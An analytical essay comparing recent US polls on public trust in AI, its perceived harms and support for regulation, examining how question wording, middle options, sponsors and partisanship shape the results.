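*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest recent figures from Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation. For Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers called random landline and mobile numbers. YouGov (2026) ran its poll with The Economist. The AI Policy Institute commissions polls about policy. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported the first of these, and the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presents a recent one.

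| Poll and date | Question and answers offered | Sample | Sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May 2026 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly: a lot, some, not much, not at all | Probability-based panel, 3,270 adults | Bentley University | 27% trust, 73% don't |
| Gallup, May 2026 | AI does more harm than good, equal amounts, or more good than harm | Same | Same | 39% harm, 52% equal, 9% good |
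| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Confidence in U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly, on a scale down to none | Probability-based panel, 5,119 adults | Pew | 59% have little or none |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | AI's impact on society over 20 years: positive, negative, equally both, not sure | Same | Same | 40% negative, 16% positive, 31% both, 13% not sure |
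| YouGov, March 2026 | AI's effects on society: entirely or mostly negative, equally both, mostly or entirely positive | Opt-in panel | The Economist | 47% negative, 16% positive, 27% both |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | AI will do more good than harm, or more harm than good, in "your day-to-day life" | Random telephone sample, 1,397 adults | Quinnipiac | 55% harm, 34% good, 11% no opinion |
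| Axios, July 2023 | Trust in technology executives to regulate AI | YouGov panel, 1,001 voters | AI Policy Institute | 82% don't trust them |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation | 1,007 likely voters | AI Policy Institute | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |

The 82% from 2023 is close to Bentley's 79% that year but doesn't confirm it, because Bentley asked about businesses using AI and the other poll asked about executives regulating it. Someone could trust a company to use AI sensibly and still not want its executives to write the rules.

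### Quinnipiac's 55% and Gallup's 39%

In Quinnipiac University's poll, 55% of respondents saw more harm than good in AI and 34% saw more good than harm, compared with 39% and 9% in Gallup's. Although Gallup found a smaller share who saw more harm, its respondents were more lopsided among those who took a side. Of that group, 81% saw more harm in Gallup's poll (39 / (39 + 9)), compared with 62% in Quinnipiac's (55 / (55 + 34)).

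The obvious explanation is that Gallup offered a middle option and Quinnipiac didn't. If this were the only difference, removing it would have moved 16 points of the 52% who chose the middle option to "more harm", 25 to "more good" and 11 to no opinion. The neutral respondents would then lean slightly towards AI, even though most of them distrust businesses that use it.

However, Quinnipiac also asked about people's own lives. Gottfried and colleagues asked one sample about effects on both society and themselves. Among those who took a side, 71% expected a negative effect on society, but only 57% expected one on themselves (31% of the whole sample, against 23% who expected a positive effect). Both questions offered the same answers, so the middle option doesn't explain this 14-point difference. The gap between Gallup and Quinnipiac is 19 points, so asking about daily life could account for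 most of it.

Two polls by the research company Ipsos suggest that the middle option matters as well. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, a majority called AI's impact on society mixed, 35% called it negative and 10% called it positive, so 78% of those taking a side were negative. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports another Ipsos poll, in which 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, leaving hardly anyone else. In that poll, 58% of those taking a side were negative. The wording also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the middle option. A pollster could do that by offering the middle option to a random half of one sample and asking the other half the same question without it.

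Respondents don't seem to choose the middle answer out of habit. In 2025, Bentley-Gallup asked the same people whether tariffs do more harm than good to the U.S. economy, and only 16% said the effects were equal, compared with 57% for AI. But another 9% were unsure about tariffs, whereas Gallup's three answers on AI add up to 100%. People with no opinion on AI may therefore have chosen "equal amounts".

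Pew offers "not sure" for this reason. Eileen Yam, a researcher there, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that AI isn't at the front of most people's minds, and that the share choosing "not sure" can reach the low twenties. In Pew's February poll, 13% chose it when asked about AI's effect on society. If 13% of Gallup's sample also had no real view and chose the middle option, 39% would have thought the harm and good were equal, the same share as saw more harm.

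### Does the result depend on the wording?

Roser compared five surveys from 2026, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Ipsos and the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg centre, and found more negative than positive answers in all of them. The size of the gap varied widely. The ABC News figures show about 1.4 negative answers for every positive one, while a June poll by Pew shows nearly six. YouGov, which wasn't in the comparison, also found more negative answers than positive ones, 47% to 16%.

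Roser goes too far in his title when he claims this is true "no matter how you ask". His comparison covers questions about AI in general, and people can be much more favourable about particular uses. Quinnipiac University found that 45% expect AI to do more harm than good in health care and 43% expect more good than harm, a difference well within the margin of error. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of adults say chatbots help their productivity and only 5% say chatbots hurt it. Only chatbot users could give either answer, so the responses don't represent everyone, but half of adults use chatbots.

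How public opinion on AI is changing is less certain than which way it leans. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Bentley-Gallup: more harm than good | – | – | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |

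Gallup's nine-point improvement in 2024 barely registers in Pew's figures. Perhaps people came to judge AI less harmful without feeling any better about it, but neither poll can show that. The largest change in Pew's series came between 2022 and 2023, so Bentley and Gallup may have started tracking opinion just after it had soured. (Roser notes that Pew's 2021 question included a definition of AI, which makes that year's figure slightly less comparable.)

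There is better evidence that views of AI worsened in 2026. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Some of the rise could come from people forming an opinion for the first time, since the share without one fell from 18% to 11%. But among people with an opinion, the share expecting more harm also rose, from 54% to 62%. The share expecting fewer job opportunities rose even more, from 56% to 70%.

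Gottfried and colleagues report that in Pew's surveys in both 2024 and 2026, 59% had little or no confidence in U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But the figure fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Pew didn't ask the question in 2025, so it would have missed a temporary rise in trust like the one Gallup found.

### The AI Policy Institute's polls

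In 2024 the AI Policy Institute described its mission as channelling public feeling about AI to "pressure lawmakers to take action", and its *New Polling* (2026) mentions a sister organisation that does advocacy. The institute recruited respondents for that poll from web panels and gave less weight to anyone who failed an attention check, a question that catches people who aren't reading.

The AI Policy Institute's polls are still useful because they ask which policies people prefer, and the Bentley-Gallup survey doesn't. In June 2026, the institute asked respondents to choose between pairs of policies, usually presenting each option with the strongest objection to it. Mandatory safety standards for extreme risks, such as AI creating bioweapons or evading human control, beat no regulation by 78% to 8%. They also beat a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. But support for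 the same ban rose to 57% when the alternative was AI built under no AI-specific rules, so a single figure for "support for a ban" would mean very little.

The 78% is also less impressive than it looks, because the no-regulation option put all responsibility on users, a position few opponents of regulation would defend. The choice between required and voluntary government review of AI models is a fairer test, and respondents preferred required review by 65% to 22%. Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports a similar result from the same poll, in which 68% supported a formal review before companies widely release their most advanced models, including 64% of Republicans.

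Critics have objected to the institute's wording before. In 2024 it polled Californians on Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of large AI models to take safety precautions. *SB 1047 Survey* (AI Policy Institute, 2024) described companies as liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they hadn't taken appropriate precautions. That standard is hard to object to, though the question also mentioned the worry that such laws would hit small developers hardest. In the poll, 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it.

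The bill's opponents also had a poll, a Chamber of Commerce survey in which 46% opposed the bill after reading a description of it that a Democratic strategist called "really badly biased", according to The American Prospect. The magazine also called the AI Policy Institute a "pro-regulation polling shop".

The AI Policy Institute responded to criticism by writing a new poll with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it when given both sides' arguments. This 37-point lead was close to July's 39 points, so the earlier wording probably hadn't created the majority. But in later questions the lead fell to 26 points when respondents chose between the two sides' arguments, and to 15 when the pollsters named prominent supporters and opponents. Voters seem to have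 favoured the bill without being firmly committed to it.

Commissioned polls on AI still attract this kind of criticism. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, accuses the polling firm Blue Rose Research of using leading questions and false choices to test messages for Democrats. ITIF accepts that the public's economic worries are real. Its complaint about false choices is also fair to raise about the AI Policy Institute's no-regulation option, but it doesn't affect the choice between required and voluntary review.

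Questions that ask only whether people support a policy have a different weakness, agreement bias. Some respondents will approve of almost any reasonable-sounding proposal. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found 89% support for independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment, 24 points higher than the share who chose required review over voluntary review. The wording and samples differ, so agreement bias may not explain the whole gap.

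The AI Policy Institute's own results show the problem more clearly. The institute found that a large majority preferred required review to voluntary review, but also that three in four likely voters supported the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge. People may prefer binding rules and still think a pledge is better than nothing. Support for the accord was highest among Republicans, at 88%, perhaps because President Trump had signed it.

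### Whom do people distrust, and with what?

The word "businesses" covers companies that Americans regard very differently. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), 67% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in small business, compared with 20% for large technology companies and 17% for big business. The low trust in businesses to use AI suggests that respondents have large companies in mind, but the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Gallup counts "some" as a favourable answer about trust in AI use and leaves it out of its confidence figures.

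People also have different technologies in mind. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes repeating an earlier poll with 500 U.S. adults, then using AI-assisted interviews to ask what they had been thinking of. The interviews showed that they hadn't all been judging the same technology. "Responsibly" is equally open to interpretation. It could mean keeping data safe (which 71% expect AI to make harder, according to Gottfried and colleagues), keeping staff, or preventing a disaster. These concerns call for different laws, and an answer of "not much" could reflect any of them.

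An unfavourable answer also doesn't show that a person cares much about the subject. In 2024 even the AI Policy Institute acknowledged that AI mattered less to voters than other political issues. That may have changed as AI has spread, but the trust question can't show whether it has, because respondents don't rank AI against anything else.

Some of the distrust is of businesses in general rather than of their use of AI. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 41% of Americans trusted businesses to act in society's interest, but only 27% trusted them on AI, so at least 14% trusted businesses in general but not on AI. In total, 73% distrusted businesses on AI, and as many as 59 of those 73 percentage points could come from people who distrusted businesses in general.

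### Is distrust of companies a mandate for regulators?

People who distrust companies may distrust the government even more. In 2025, 43% of Americans trusted businesses to act in society's interest and 31% trusted the federal government. Bentley University's *Americans trust business more than federal government* includes opposite interpretations of these figures from two of the university's professors. Kristi Minnick, who teaches finance, calls the public's confidence "a mandate" for companies to tackle problems such as unequal pay. Jeff Gulati, a political scientist, says it isn't a vote of confidence in business, since the federal government sets a very low bar and most people don't trust businesses either.

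Gulati's interpretation fits the numbers better, but the same low bar weakens the argument that distrust of companies supports federal regulation. State regulators are in a stronger position because Bentley-Gallup found that 50% of respondents trusted state and local governments, a larger share than trusted businesses.

Supporters of regulation can reply that pollsters have asked about it directly. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of respondents said the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI, while 13% said it is doing enough. That poll didn't offer "too much" as an answer, but the survey for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* did. In that survey, 65% said the government had done too little, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Among Republicans, 53% said too little.

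Support for more regulation also comes from people without a mainly negative view of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 57% of people with an equally positive and negative view wanted more regulation, as did 47% of those with a somewhat positive view. The 57% figure suggests that many respondents who were neutral on Gallup's harm question would also favour more regulation.

People can want more regulation without expecting it to work. In Gottfried and colleagues' Pew survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two-thirds of respondents had similar doubts about government policy. If Annenberg's 65% who want the government to do more and Pew's 67% who doubt it will regulate well both hold for the whole population, at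 least 32% of adults hold both views. The doubts are also partisan. Between 2024 and 2026, the share lacking confidence in the government on AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans, with a Republican president taking office in between.

Legislators can't learn from any of these questions which rules people would choose after thinking about them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a slower method, the deliberative poll. In October 2025, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law, and the researchers compared their views with those of control groups. A deliberative poll can test whether people still support a law after discussing its details, but it measures the opinions of people who have had a discussion that most voters won't have.
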